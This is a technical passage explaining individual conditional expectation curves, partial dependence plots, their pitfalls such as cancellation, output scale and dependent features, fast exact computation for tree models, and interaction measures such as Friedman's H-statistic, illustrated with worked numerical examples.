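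The pattern matters a great deal for the choice of treatment if it is real, but the evidence is limited. The model explains about 40% of the variation in the scores of the same 156 patients it was fitted to, and a flexible model with 38 features can fit a good deal of noise in so few patients. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a review for clinical researchers, warns that differences between ICE curves can come from noise, overfitting or limited data instead of real differences between patients. Goldstein and colleagues check for this by hiding the plot among 19 others from models fitted to artificial additive data, and the real one is easy to pick out. This is evidence that some interaction exists, but it does not confirm the size of any one patient's predicted benefit.

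The third case uses 5,000 white wines from the *vinho verde* region of Portugal. A small neural network uses 11 chemical measurements to predict the median score of three blind tasters. The average curve rises in a straight line with pH, which is higher for less acidic wines. The individual curves for wines high in alcohol generally rise too, but for many wines low in alcohol, the predicted score first falls as pH increases, then rises.

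The dots show that none of the low-alcohol wines has its own pH in the range of the later rise, so the rise is an extrapolation, which the model probably carries over from the stronger wines. The plot is better evidence about this particular network than about wine, because the network explains only about 37% of the variation in scores, and the paper warns that such networks are very sensitive to their settings. The wine plot is also much harder to pick out than the depression plot in the same hidden-plot check.

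### The scale of the output

Whether ICE curves are parallel depends on the scale of the vertical axis. This matters most for models that predict a probability *p*, because many of them first compute a score on the log-odds scale, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and then convert it to a probability. For instance, logistic regression without interaction terms is additive on the log-odds scale.

Suppose that a feature raises the log-odds by 1 in every row. The table shows what happens to the probabilities of two rows.

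| | Log-odds before | Log-odds after | Probability before | Probability after | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row A | −2 | −1 | 0.12 | 0.27 | +0.15 |
| Row B | 2 | 3 | 0.88 | 0.95 | +0.07 |

The two curves are parallel on the log-odds scale, but on the probability scale row A's curve rises twice as much, because row B's is already close to 1. By the parallel-curves test, it is therefore correct to conclude that there is no interaction on the log-odds scale and that there is one on the probability scale. Curves can also be parallel as probabilities but not as log-odds. For example, if one curve rises from 0.10 to 0.20 and another from 0.50 to 0.60, their log-odds rise by 0.81 and 0.41.

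A change of scale that preserves order, such as converting log-odds into probabilities, does not change whether a curve rises, falls or stays flat. The interactions in the four-row example, the simulation and the depression trial all involve curves that go in opposite directions, so no such change could remove them. When all the curves go the same way and differ only in steepness, a different scale may make them parallel.

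The textbook chapter *Partial-dependence Profiles* draws the age curves of 25 random people from the Titanic data. Most of the curves drop sharply between ages 2 and 18, and they are not parallel, which the chapter takes as a sign of non-additive effects. This is correct for probabilities, but the scale alone may account for part of the difference, because a person with a predicted survival chance of 0.1 cannot lose another 0.3.

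The cervical cancer example in *Individual Conditional Expectation (ICE)* is stronger. A random forest predicts the probability of cancer from a woman's risk factors. For most women the prediction starts to rise between the ages of about 45 and 50, but for a few whose prediction is already above 0.4 at a young age, it hardly changes with age. The probability scale cannot explain this difference. Equal steps in log-odds produce larger changes in probability near 0.4 than near zero, so the scale alone would make these few women's curves rise more than the others'.

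Analysts can usually choose the scale of the predictions. scikit-learn can plot either the predicted probabilities or the model's raw score, which for logistic regression is the log-odds. ICEbox can convert probabilities to log-odds, and Goldstein and colleagues used that scale for 332 Pima Indians, 109 of whom had diabetes. In their random forest, the predicted risk rises on average with the thickness of the skin over the triceps, a rough measure of obesity. But among people with similarly thick skin, many have flat curves and others have curves that climb steeply. The probability scale is better for telling a patient how much a change would matter, while the model's own scale is better for finding which features interact in the model.

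A logarithmic axis suits a model that multiplies positive functions of single features. The ICE curves of such a model are scaled copies of one another, so they fan out as they rise on an ordinary axis but are parallel on a logarithmic one. Liu and Hiabu (2026), in *Beyond Additive Decompositions*, build a regression model from such products, but it subtracts some of them from others, so the curves of the whole model would not be parallel on a logarithmic axis.

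### Too many curves

With thousands of rows, the curves merge into a solid band that hides the few unusual ones. Transparent lines help up to a point, but with enough rows the analyst has to draw fewer curves, and how they are chosen matters.

The R package described in *vivid* (2022) draws 30 randomly chosen curves by default, so that each stays visible. A random sample can miss a small group of rows that behave differently from the rest. If the group makes up 5% of the rows, 30 random curves include none of it about one time in five, and if it makes up 1%, about three times in four.

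Some software chooses rows by their outcome or prediction instead. The h2o software takes the rows at the deciles of the observed outcome, which gives ten curves however large the data set is. *SpICE* (2023), a paper on spatial data, describes this as oversimplified and recommends a sample with some curves from each part of the data, drawn as transparent lines. *On the Art and Science of Machine Learning Explanations* (2018) draws curves at the minimum, the maximum and each decile of the model's predictions. These curves cover the full range of heights but may miss differences in shape caused by interactions. In the four-row model, the two rows with *x* = 0 have the same prediction of 10 whether *g* is 0 or 1, but one curve rises and the other falls, so a sample containing only one of them would miss half the pattern.

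Another approach is to group similar curves and draw one line per group. ICEbox (2026) does this with k-means, a standard clustering method where the user sets the number of groups, and can centre the curves first. Britton (2019), in *VINE*, found that grouping by the distance between the raw curves gave clearly unsuitable groups, but comparing their slopes worked well. This is probably because the raw distance mostly measures differences in height. VINE then describes each group with a simple rule on one feature, a step towards separate plots for separate regions of the data.

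Clustering always returns groups, even when the rows don't fall into any. For *X*₂ in the simulation, two groups are right because the slopes are about −5 or +5. For *X*₃, the jumps vary continuously between −10 and +10, so any number of groups is arbitrary.

Models with many features have too many ICE plots to inspect, as well as too many curves. *PDPilot*, a tool for Python notebooks, ranks and filters the plots and clusters the curves. When the user picks a cluster in one feature's plot, the tool highlights that cluster's rows in all the other plots. Its developers studied how seven machine-learning practitioners used it.

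### Measuring the curves

Features are often ranked by the standard deviation of the partial dependence curve over the grid. In the simulation, this is close to zero for *X*₂ because the curve is flat. Palar and colleagues instead take the standard deviation of each ICE curve. They report the mean of these values across the rows, which measures how much the feature matters, and their standard deviation across the rows, which measures how much its influence varies. This needs no more model runs than the partial dependence curve does.

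They tested the measures on Goldstein's formula without the noise, with 10,000 curves. The last two rows of the table give the same measures for the four-row example.

| Feature | Spread of the average curve | Mean spread of the ICE curves | Variation of that spread between rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, *X*₁ | 0.116 | 0.116 | 0.000 |
| Simulation, *X*₂ | 0.003 | 2.908 | 0.000 |
| Simulation, *X*₃ | 0.010 | 2.505 | 1.449 |
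| Four rows, *x* | 0 | 3.16 | 0 |
| Four rows, *g* | 7.07 | 7.07 | 3.65 |

The average curve ranks *X*₁ first, although *X*₁ has by far the smallest effect on any single row. The mean spread of the ICE curves correctly ranks it last.

Neither of the new figures detects every interaction. The variation between rows is zero for *X*₂, because a line that falls by 5 per unit has the same spread as one that rises by 5. Palar and colleagues point this out and recommend looking at the curves. They also treat equal values in the first two columns as a sign that there is no interaction, but the feature *g* is a counterexample. Switching *g* from 0 to 1 raises the prediction by 4, 8, 12 and 16 in the four rows, so *g* interacts with *x*. The two columns are still equal because every change is upwards and nothing cancels in the average. Their own proof covers models that multiply a function of the plotted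 feature by a function of the other features, and it shows that the two values are equal whenever the function of the other features is never negative.

A feature has no interaction in the plotted rows exactly when it passes both checks, meaning that the first two columns agree and the third is zero. The spread of the average curve is never larger than the average spread of the ICE curves, just as the average of several arrows is never longer than their average length. The two are equal only if the centred curves are scaled copies of one another, like arrows that all point the same way. If the ICE curves also have equal spreads, the centred curves are identical, so the original curves are parallel.

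A third measure is the correlation between each ICE curve and the average curve, which shows whether other features change the direction or shape of the effect. Palar and colleagues used it on 6,600 simulated drag values for 510 wing profiles at 13 angles to the airflow. The standard deviation of the correlations was 0.011 for the angle itself and 0.829 for one parameter of the wing's lower surface. Raising that parameter increases the predicted drag at positive angles and reduces it at smaller ones, so its average curve is a poor guide for a designer working at a particular angle.

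The correlation ignores the size of the effect. In a second application, to the bending of a wind turbine's tower, the correlation varied most for the direction of the wind relative to the platform, although that direction had almost no influence on the result. The correlation is also undefined when the average curve is flat, so Palar and colleagues leave it out when that curve's spread is below 0.5% of the mean spread of the ICE curves. All three measures assume independent features, which is reasonable when engineers choose the inputs of a simulation but rarely true of data on flats or patients.

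## Partial dependence plots: the average of the curves

ICE plots become crowded as the number of rows grows, and many analysts want a single line per feature. A partial dependence plot provides one by averaging the ICE curves at each grid value. Friedman first defined this average for a whole population. Let *z* be a value of the plotted feature and *C* the other features, which vary from row to row. The partial dependence is

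PD(*z*) = E[*f*(*z*, *C*)],

where the expectation E is the mean over the marginal distribution of *C* in that population. Since nobody knows this distribution exactly, Friedman estimates the mean from the *n* rows of the training data:

PD(*z*) ≈ [*f*(*z*, *c*₁) + … + *f*(*z*, *c*ₙ)] / *n*.

As before, *c*ᵢ stands for the values of row *i*'s other features, so each term is the height of one ICE curve at *z*. Greenwell (2017), the paper on the R package *pdp*, turns the formula into a procedure that handles all the rows at once. The procedure sets the plotted feature to one grid value in every row, averages the model's predictions, and repeats this for the next grid value.

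### A flat average of sloping curves

The table applies the procedure to *x* in the four-row example.

| | *x* = 0 | *x* = 1 | *x* = 2 | *x* = 3 | *x* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rows 1 and 2 (*g* = 1) | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 |
| Rows 3 and 4 (*g* = 0) | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Average of the four rows | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The PD curve is a flat line at 10, although every row's curve has a slope of +2 or −2. The PD plot for *g* has two bars, with heights of 5 for *g* = 0 and 15 for *g* = 1.

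The flat line shows only that the mean prediction is the same whichever grid value all the rows are given. This may be enough for someone who cares only about the total over all rows. Concluding that the model ignores *x* requires further information, for example that the model is additive or that no two curves move in opposite directions. Some software for boosted trees can force the prediction never to fall as a feature rises. Under that constraint, a flat average does mean that every curve is flat, because no curve can fall to offset a rise in another.

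If a PD curve rises between two grid values, at least one row's prediction must rise too, though it may be only one. For example, if one row's prediction rises by 10 and the other nine fall by 1 each, the average rises by 0.1.

The slopes of the individual curves cancel exactly when they sum to zero, even if the numbers of positive and negative slopes differ. Palar and colleagues give the example of equal shares of the data with positive and negative relationships, but the average is also flat if two-thirds of the rows have a slope of −1 and one-third a slope of +2. Adding a fifth row with *g* = 1 to the four-row example would give three slopes of +2 and two of −2, which average to 0.4, so the line would rise. The PD curve therefore depends on the data set as well as the model, and it can differ between last year's customers and this year's even if the model has not changed.

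Partial cancellation is probably more common than a perfectly flat line. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues, 2024) uses the model *x*₁ + 2*x*₁*x*₂, where both features have a mean of zero. The term 2*x*₁*x*₂ averages to zero over *x*₂, so the PD curve for *x*₁ is a straight line with a slope of 1. A row's own slope is 1 + 2*x*₂, which is 3 for a row with *x*₂ = 1 and −1 for a row with *x*₂ = −1. The PD plot doesn't show that the model's output falls with *x*₁ for some rows.

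Friedman calls the average a useful summary if the shape of the individual curve does not depend too strongly on the values of the other features. He checks this by drawing a few individual curves next to the average. In the four-row example, a single curve is enough to reveal the cancellation, because its slope is 2 or −2 while the average is flat.

He also proposes a numerical check, which works less well here. It computes the partial dependence on the plotted feature, and separately on all the other features together, then measures how closely the two reproduce the model's predictions for the training rows. In the four-row example, the multiple correlation is 0.98, where 1 would mean the model is additive at those rows. The check uses only the rows' own values. Since *x* is small in every row with *g* = 1 and large in every row with *g* = 0, it never compares the model's two branches at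 the same *x*, where they differ most visibly.

### When the average has the right shape

Friedman identified two cases in which the PD curve shows the feature's true contribution to the model. Each takes one line to derive.

- If the model is additive in the plotted feature, *f*(*z*, *c*) = *a*(*z*) + *b*(*c*), the average over the rows is *a*(*z*) plus the mean of *b*. The mean of *b* does not depend on *z*, so the PD curve is *a*(*z*) shifted up or down.
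- If the model is multiplicative, *f*(*z*, *c*) = *a*(*z*) × *b*(*c*), the average is *a*(*z*) times the mean of *b*. The PD curve is *a*(*z*) stretched or squeezed.

In the flat-price model, if the flats in the data have three rooms on average, the PD curve for area is 3,000*z* + 15,000. Its slope equals the model's price per square metre, no matter how strongly area and number of rooms are correlated. Friedman uses this property to argue against averaging only over rows with similar values of the plotted feature.

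The multiplicative case also requires the mean of *b* to be nonzero, a condition Friedman leaves out. If the mean is zero, the PD curve is flat, and if it is negative, the curve is *a*(*z*) upside down. The four-row model's prediction is 10 + 2*x* × *s*, where *s* is +1 for *g* = 1 and −1 for *g* = 0. Apart from the constant 10, this is a product, but *s* has a mean of zero over the four rows, so the PD curve for *x* is flat. In Liu and Hiabu's model, the factors of each product are all positive, so the product's PD curves recover their shapes.

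Both are special cases of *f*(*z*, *c*) = *a*(*z*) × *b*(*c*) + *d*(*c*), for which the PD curve is *a*(*z*) times the mean of *b*, plus the mean of *d*. Every ICE curve of such a model is a stretched and shifted copy of *a*(*z*), and so is the PD curve unless the mean of *b* is zero.

In an additive model, the PD curves of all the features together determine every prediction. Friedman's model of income is an example. He fitted boosted trees to two-thirds of the 9,409 questionnaires and used the rest to choose the number of trees. A tree with one split uses only one feature, so a sum of such trees is additive. Larger trees can include interactions, but they barely reduced the error. With the usual squared-error criterion, the average error was 0.60 of that of the best constant guess for trees with one split, and 0.59 for trees with 20. He therefore kept the additive model, and the PD plots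 show its terms.

Friedman plots the six most influential features, with bars for the categorical ones. Predicted income rises with age up to the group aged 45 to 54 and then falls. The plots fully describe how these features contribute to the model, but they are far from completely describing income, because the model's error is still 60% of the error from guessing the same income for everyone.

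Comparing tree sizes helps test whether single-feature plots can be complete. Friedman also predicted the titanium content of 13,317 garnets from other chemical measurements and the type of rock region. With the version of boosting he preferred for these data, the relative error was 0.57 with one split per tree and 0.43 with five. The garnet model therefore depends on interactions, so its single-feature PD plots leave out part of the model.

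### Averaging predictions or averaging inputs

A PD curve averages the model's predictions, though people often mistakenly describe it as the prediction when all other features are at their averages. The two can differ. Suppose a model predicts *x* × *z*², and *z* is 0 in half the rows and 2 in the other half. The predictions are 0 and 4*x*, so the partial dependence on *x* is 2*x*. The mean of *z* is 1, and the prediction at *z* = 1 is *x*.

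The PD curve can also differ in shape from the curve for an average customer. Suppose one customer lives at position 0 on a street and another at position 2, and a model predicts each customer's walking distance to a kiosk at position *x*. Each customer's ICE curve is a V that touches zero at their home. The PD curve is flat at 1 between the two homes, because moving the kiosk towards one customer moves it away from the other by the same distance. For a customer at the average position, 1, the curve is a V that touches zero at *x* = 1. This V suggests that *x* = 1 is the best place for the kiosk, although the average walk is the same anywhere between the two homes.

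The two calculations agree if, at each value of the plotted feature, the prediction is a constant plus a weighted sum of the other features. The weights can change with the plotted feature, so a model that predicts *x* × *z* meets this condition, but few flexible models do.

Zhu and Rastelli (2026), in *Green Finance and Carbon Emissions*, define partial dependence correctly but then describe it wrongly. They model carbon emissions per unit of economic output in 30 Chinese provinces, and their partial dependence curve rises until their index of green finance reaches about 0.3 and then falls. They estimate the curve by averaging predictions over all the provinces and years in the training data, but explain that the effects of the other variables are "held at their average levels". That would make it the curve of a single invented average province, which might have a different shape. The description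 also cannot be literally true, because one of their features is the region (eastern, central or western), which has no average.

Some software holds the other features fixed instead of averaging over the rows. The app in *Zero-Inflated Model Lab* does this and labels the result "partial dependence". According to Greenwell, the R package plotmo describes its default plot as "a poor man's partial dependence plot". It holds numerical features at their medians and categorical ones at their first category. Holding features fixed takes one prediction per grid value, instead of one for every row at each grid value, and for an additive model the curve has the same shape as the PD curve. In the four-row example, holding *g* at its first category, 0, gives the falling line 10 − 2*x* instead of the flat PD curve.

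### Cost and grid

A PD curve needs as many predictions as an ICE plot of all the rows. Greenwell uses the Boston data as an example, which has 506 rows and 446 different values for the average number of rooms per home. A grid of all 446 values needs 225,676 predictions for this one feature. A grid of 30 evenly spaced values needs 15,180 and, in his view, still gives very reasonable results.

Averaging over a sample of the rows also saves time. For an additive model, even a single row gives the right shape, and the sample affects only the height. If the model has interactions, the sample has to represent the mix of curves. Liu and colleagues measured the importance of features and interactions from PD functions in 96 data sets, using either all the training rows or a sample. The figures for some of the most important terms were off by more than 30% in 18 of the data sets when the sample had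 50 rows, and in 9 when it had 100. They recommend computing the curves with 100 rows, repeating with 200 and checking that the results closely match.

A coarse grid can miss a narrow feature of the curve. *Woodelf++* gives the example of a television ratings model whose curve peaks sharply between 11:30 and 13:00. A grid of 6:00, 10:00, 14:00 and 18:00 would miss the peak. Another example is a fraud model that has learned to flag users who leave their salary at the default value of 60,000. Even a grid of 1,000 evenly spaced salaries might not include that value.

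For models made of decision trees, a finite grid can give the exact PD curve. A tree's prediction can change only where the feature crosses a split threshold, so the PD curve is constant between neighbouring thresholds. The paper calls a plot with one grid value per threshold a "full PDP". For the transaction amount in a set of fraud data, 66 thresholds give the exact curve, whereas 100 evenly spaced values still miss some of the jumps. The exact curve is a good way to find the jumps, but it is not always the most readable, since some of them may come from overfitting.

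### Decile marks and the vertical axis

Friedman draws marks along the bottom of his plots at the deciles, the nine values that divide the rows into ten equal groups. They show how much data supports each part of the curve. Suppose ticket prices run from 0 to 500 but nine-tenths of the tickets cost less than 50. All nine marks then fall in the leftmost tenth of the plot, and the rest of the curve covers prices that only a tenth of the rows have. Greenwell's package can add marks for the lowest and highest values, beyond which the curve is extrapolation. In the four-row example, this happens at the grid value *x* = 0, because the smallest *x* in the data is 1. The marks show the distribution of one feature at a time, so they don't reveal unlikely combinations of features.

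As with ceteris paribus plots, comparing panels requires a common vertical scale. Friedman's income plots do not have one, as he notes under them.

Authors also centre PD curves in different ways. Friedman shifts each income curve so its mean over the data is zero, while *Woodelf++* subtracts the model's mean prediction. The two methods give the same result for an additive model but can differ for other models. In the four-row example, the PD curve is 10 everywhere and the mean prediction is 8, so the first method puts the flat line at 0 and the second puts it at +2.

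For classifiers, the PD curve also depends on the scale used for averaging. By default, Greenwell's package averages a score that, with two classes, equals half the log-odds. An analyst who prefers probabilities has to convert each prediction before averaging, because converting the average gives a different result. If two rows have log-odds of 0 and 4, their probabilities are 0.50 and 0.98, with a mean of 0.74. The mean log-odds is 2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.88. The result for additive models holds only on the scale on which the model is additive. For a logistic regression without interactions, the PD curve on the log-odds scale is a straight line whose slope is the feature's coefficient. On the probability scale it is curved, and its shape depends on the rows' other features.

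### The weighted tree traversal

For decision trees, Friedman found a shortcut that does not need the data once the tree is built. For each grid value, the algorithm starts at the top of the tree with a weight of 1 and moves down.

- At a split on the plotted feature, it follows the branch that the grid value belongs to and keeps the weight.
- At a split on any other feature, it follows both branches and multiplies the weight by the share of training rows that went each way at that split.

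At the end it adds up the values of the leaves it reached, each multiplied by its weight. It then combines the results of the individual trees the same way the model combines their predictions.

The shortcut can give the wrong answer when features are dependent, because the shares at a lower split come only from the rows that reached it. Take ten rows in which a feature *x* is either low or high:

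| | *g* = 1 | *g* = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Low *x* | 4 rows | 1 row |
| High *x* | 1 row | 4 rows |

Suppose a model predicts 10 if *g* = 1 and 0 if *g* = 0, so *x* has no effect. One tree can represent this with a single split on *g*. Another can split on *x* first and then on *g* in both branches, with the same prediction for every possible row. The direct average over all ten rows is 5 for both values of *x*. The shortcut gives different results for the two trees:

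| Computation of the PD for *x* | Low *x* | High *x* |
|---|---|---|
| Direct average, either tree | 5 | 5 |
| Traversal, tree that splits on *g* only | 5 | 5 |
| Traversal, tree that splits on *x*, then *g* | 8 | 2 |

In the second tree, four of the five rows with low *x* have *g* = 1, so the traversal weights the prediction of 10 by 0.8. For high *x* the weight is 0.2. The curve therefore falls from 8 to 2, even though the model's predictions do not depend on *x*. In effect, the traversal averages over rows with similar *x*, the kind of average Friedman argues against in the same paper.

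Liu and colleagues prove that two trees with identical predictions can get different values from this approximation, and that more data does not necessarily remove the error. In 33 of their 96 data sets, the traversal's importance figure for at least one leading term was off by more than 30%, a worse result than the exact computation gave with a sample of only 50 rows. In data on adults' incomes, the exact method shows that being of prime working age slightly favours husbands over wives in the model's predictions, while the traversal shows no difference.

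scikit-learn uses the approximate traversal by default for the tree models that support it. It calls this method "recursion" and the direct average "brute". Because ICE curves require the direct method, a PD line drawn alone can differ from the one drawn over the ICE curves of the same model. The traversal implicitly uses the training data even if the user supplies a different data set, and uses the supplied data only to choose the grid.

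### Exact averages for trees

The direct average can be fast for trees too. FastPD, an algorithm by Liu and colleagues, computes the PD of a single tree at *z* as a sum over its leaves. A leaf contributes only if *z* passes all the tests on the plotted feature along the path to it. Its contribution is its value times the share of all rows that pass the other tests on that path. In the second tree above, the leaf for low *x* and *g* = 1 has the value 10, and half of the ten rows have *g* = 1, which gives the correct 5. The traversal instead takes the share from only the rows with low *x*.

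These shares do not depend on *z*, so the algorithm goes through the rows only once and reuses the shares for every grid value. The direct method goes through all the rows again for each grid value.

*Woodelf++* (2026) uses the same separation but treats each path from the top of a tree to a leaf on its own. It turns the path into a logical formula about which tests the grid value passes and which tests a row passes. Evaluating these formulas with only the plotted feature taken from the grid and all the others from the data gives the partial dependence. With *k* grid values, *n* rows, *p* features and *T* trees of depth *D* with *L* leaves each, the direct method takes time proportional to *k* × *p* × *n* × *T* × *D*. The time for Woodelf++ grows with *n* × *T* × *L* + *k* × *T* × *L* × *D* + *T* × *L* × 2^*D* × *D*. The number of rows and the grid size are in separate terms, so a finer grid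 adds almost no time on a large data set.

The developers timed the methods on models with 100 trees of depth at most 6. The fraud data have 472,432 rows and 397 features, and the network intrusion data have 4,898,431 rows and 127 features. The times are for the PD curves of all features, and those marked "est." are the developers' estimates.

| Data and grid | scikit-learn, direct | FastPD | Woodelf++ |
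|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud, 5 values | 58.5 minutes | 99 seconds | 14.5 seconds |
| Fraud, 100 values | 19 hours (est.) | 99 seconds | 14.8 seconds |
| Fraud, all thresholds | 59.3 minutes | 98 seconds | 11.8 seconds |
| Intrusions, 5 values | 72.1 minutes | 520 seconds | 95.6 seconds |
| Intrusions, 100 values | 17 hours (est.) | 519 seconds | 96.2 seconds |

A graphics processor cuts the last two Woodelf++ times to about 33 seconds. The two fast algorithms differ in speed by a factor of about six, though part of the difference may come from the software, since FastPD runs in R and Woodelf++ in Python. The gap between these algorithms and scikit-learn's direct method is much larger and grows with the size of the grid.

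scikit-learn's traversal is still the fastest of all with five grid values, at 3.3 seconds for the fraud data and 5.5 for the intrusions. But the exact curves for half a million rows now take only about 11 seconds longer, so speed is a weak reason to accept the traversal's errors when features are dependent.

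## Plotting two features and detecting interactions

In the four-row example, the partial dependence curve for *x* is flat because the rows with *g* = 1 and the rows with *g* = 0 have opposite slopes. Varying *x* and *g* together shows both slopes. In *Greedy Function Approximation*, Friedman defines partial dependence for any subset of the features. For two features with values *z* and *w*, the estimate is

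PD(*z*, *w*) ≈ [*f*(*z*, *w*, *c*₁) + … + *f*(*z*, *w*, *c*ₙ)] / *n*,

where *c*ᵢ now stands for row *i*'s values of all the features except those two. The procedure overwrites both features in every copied row and averages the predictions, once for each combination of *z* and *w*.

The four-row model has no features other than *x* and *g* to average over, so its two-feature PD is the model itself, 10 + 2*x* for *g* = 1 and 10 − 2*x* for *g* = 0.

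If one feature is categorical, the best display is usually a line for each category, here one rising and one falling. Two numerical features need a plot with a third dimension. Greenwell's package can draw a heat map, a contour map or a tilted surface, and he shows all three for Boston home values against the number of rooms and the percentage of lower-status residents.

It is hard to judge from such a map whether two features interact. A model that predicts (*x* + *w*)² contains an interaction, the term 2*xw*, but it has the same straight diagonal contours as an additive model that predicts *x* + *w*. Only their spacing differs. The interaction is easier to see if you pick a few values of *w* and plot the prediction against *x* for each. Between *x* = 0 and *x* = 2, the line for *w* = 0 rises by 4 and the line for *w* = 2 rises by 12. If the two features did not interact, the lines would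 be parallel.

### Subtracting the one-feature curves

Without an interaction, the two-feature PD is the sum of the two one-feature PD curves, apart from a constant. Subtracting both curves therefore leaves only the interaction and a constant. In the example, the PD for *x* is 10 everywhere and the PD for *g* is 15 or 5. At *x* = 1 and *g* = 1, the two-feature PD is 12, so the subtraction gives 12 − 10 − 15 = −13. An additive model would leave the same number in every cell. Adding back 10, the mean of either one-feature curve, removes the constant, so the remainders are all 0 when there is no interaction.

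| | *x* = 0 | *x* = 1 | *x* = 2 | *x* = 3 | *x* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *g* = 1 | −5 | −3 | −1 | +1 | +3 |
| *g* = 0 | +5 | +3 | +1 | −1 | −3 |

The −3 means that the two one-feature curves together overstate the prediction there by 3. A heat map of the remainders can show a moderate interaction that is invisible in the original map, where large one-feature effects take up most of the colour range. The new map has its own colour scale, though, so a trivial remainder can look large unless the reader checks the numbers.

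### Gallium and zirconium in garnets

In Friedman's model of titanium in 13,317 garnets, the two most influential features are the concentrations of gallium and zirconium, and their two-feature plot shows a strong interaction. When either element is at its lowest, the predicted titanium hardly changes with the other, but the effect of each grows as the other increases. Friedman also finds a somewhat weaker interaction between manganese oxide and zirconium.

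The gallium and zirconium pattern resembles a product of the two elements' effects. If it were exactly a product, the PD curve for gallium would have the right shape but would be too steep for garnets with little zirconium and too flat for garnets with a lot. Friedman judges the strength of the interaction by eye. Many of the concentrations are highly skewed, with many outliers, so there may be few garnets in the corner where both elements are high and the effect is largest.

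Pairs of features seem to account for most of what the one-feature plots miss. The relative error fell from 0.57 with one split per tree to 0.46 with two and 0.43 with five. A tree with two splits can combine at most two features, so pairs provide 0.11 of the 0.14 improvement.

### Cost and empty cells

A two-feature partial dependence plot on a 50 by 50 grid has 2,500 cells. With 1,000 rows of data, each cell takes 1,000 predictions, so the plot needs 2.5 million, compared with 50,000 for one feature on a grid of 50 points. Ten features form 45 pairs, and plotting them all would take 112.5 million predictions. A 20 by 20 grid reduces each plot to 400,000 predictions.

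If each row is assigned to its nearest grid point, 1,000 rows can occupy at most 1,000 of the 2,500 cells, so at least 60% of the cells contain no data even when the features are independent. When the features are dependent, many more cells are empty because the rows concentrate in a band across the map. The model still produces a prediction for every cell, and the map colours empty cells the same way as cells with data.

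Greenwell's package can hide everything outside the convex hull of the data, which is the area inside a rubber band stretched around all the points. In the example, with *g* treated as a number, this leaves only the four of ten grid cells that match actual rows. But the hull can include empty areas. If one feature is large only where the other is small, the rows form an L, and the hull also covers the gap between its arms. A single outlier can stretch the hull too. Leaving out cells with fewer than a chosen number of rows avoids both problems, though the minimum is arbitrary. Neither method checks whether the plotted values are realistic in combination with the remaining features.

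### The H-statistic

A score for each pair of features can help an analyst decide which of the 45 plots to look at. The best known is the H-statistic, which Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive Learning via Rule Ensembles*, derive from partial dependence. For features *j* and *k*,

*H*² = Σ [PDⱼₖ − PDⱼ − PDₖ]² / Σ PDⱼₖ²,

where the sums run over the rows, each PD function takes the row's own values, and each has its mean over the rows subtracted first. *H*² is the share of the variation in the two-feature PD that the sum of the one-feature curves does not reproduce. If the model has no interaction between the two features, it is zero.

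In the four-row example, the predictions are 12, 14, 4 and 2, with a mean of 8. The PD for *g* is 15, 15, 5 and 5, with a mean of 10.

| Row | Two-feature PD, centred | PD for *x*, centred | PD for *g*, centred | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +4 | 0 | +5 | −1 |
| 2 | +6 | 0 | +5 | +1 |
| 3 | −4 | 0 | −5 | +1 |
| 4 | −6 | 0 | −5 | −1 |

The squared remainders add up to 4 and the squares of the two-feature PD to 104, so *H*² = 4/104, or about 0.04.

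Suppose the data contain eight rows, one for each combination of *x* = 1, 2, 3, 4 and *g* = 0, 1. The same model has the same one-feature PD curves as before, because the mean of *x* is still 2.5 and half the rows still have *g* = 1. The remainders are −3, −1, +1 and +3 for *g* = 1, and the signs are reversed for *g* = 0. The squared remainders add up to 40 and the squared two-feature PD values add up to 240, so *H*² = 40/240, or about 0.17.

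The score is four times as high because the eight rows cover cells that the four rows miss. In the table of remainders, the four rows occupy the cells with −3, −1, −1 and −3. *H*² subtracts their mean, −2, which leaves −1, +1, +1 and −1. None of the four rows fall in the cells with positive remainders, so those cells do not count. Each score is correct as a share of the variation among the predictions for its own rows. But an analyst who saw only the 0.04 would probably dismiss the interaction, even though it reverses the effect of *x*.

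Dependent features can also push the score the other way. *H*² is usually described as a number between 0 and 1, which is true for independent features but not in general. For example, a model that predicts *x* × *w* gives 4, 4 and 5 for three rows with (*x*, *w*) equal to (1, 4), (2, 2) and (4, 1.25). The sum of the one-feature curves varies much more than these predictions, so *H*² is about 4.7.

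### Using H to rank interactions

*H*² can rank interactions wrongly even when the features are independent, because the denominator includes the features' separate effects. Suppose a model predicts *ax*₁ + *bx*₂ + *dx*₁*x*₂, with both features spread evenly between −1 and 1. The variance of each feature is 1/3 and that of their product is 1/9, so

*H*² = (*d*²/9) / (*a*²/3 + *b*²/3 + *d*²/9).

Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio (2022), in *REPID*, simulated a model of this kind with four features, in which *x*₂ interacts with both *x*₁ and *x*₃. They fitted a correctly specified linear model to 1,000 rows and repeated this 30 times. The formula gives the following scores for their settings.

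| Setting | True interaction with *x*₂ | *H*² for *x*₁ and *x*₂ | *H*² for *x*₃ and *x*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All coefficients 1 | equally strong | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Separate effect of *x*₁ cut to 0.1 | equally strong | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| All separate effects 0.1, coefficient of *x*₁*x*₂ raised to 2 | *x*₁ twice as strong | 0.99 | 0.94 |

In the second setting, *x*₁ appears to interact more strongly than *x*₃ only because its own effect is weaker. In the third, one interaction is twice as strong as the other, but both scores are close to 1. The simulated averages had the same errors. In another setting, where *x*₁ and *x*₂ had a correlation of about 0.9, their score fell below that of *x*₃ and *x*₂. When the features rise and fall together, their separate effects reinforce each other, which adds about 0.6 to the score's denominator, previously 0.78.

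Friedman and Popescu designed the score to detect interactions, and note that a clear interaction may still have little effect on the predictions. To find influential interactions, they suggest dividing by the variation of the model's full prediction instead. All pairs then have the same denominator, which corrects the ranking in the second and third settings. Herbinger and colleagues compared only the standard version. The new denominator does not help when features are dependent, because dependence alters the numerator too. In the four-row example, the two-feature PD is already the full prediction, so the score would still be 0.04.

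*A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (Greenwell, Boehmke and McCarthy, 2018) bases an alternative score on how much a PD curve varies. For two features, one computes the standard deviation of the first feature's curve at each value of the second and measures how much these standard deviations differ. One then repeats the calculation with the features swapped and averages the two results. The score was wrong in one of the REPID settings, the one with the weaker separate effect of *x*₁.

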